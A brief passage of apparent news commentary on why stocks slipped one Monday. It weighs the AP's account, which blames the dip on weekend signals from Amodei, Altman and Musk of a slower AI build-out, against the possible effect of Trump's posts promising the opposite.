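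Financial markets reacted that Monday too, but probably not to Trump. Stocks slipped in morning trading, which the AP, on ABC News, attributed to the prospect of a slower build-out that would reduce demand for chips and construction materials. Amodei, Altman and Musk had raised that prospect over the weekend, while the markets were closed. Trump was promising the opposite, so if investors believed him, his posts should have raised AI stocks. He published the first one around the time the market opened, so any effect it had is very hard to separate from the reaction to the weekend's news.
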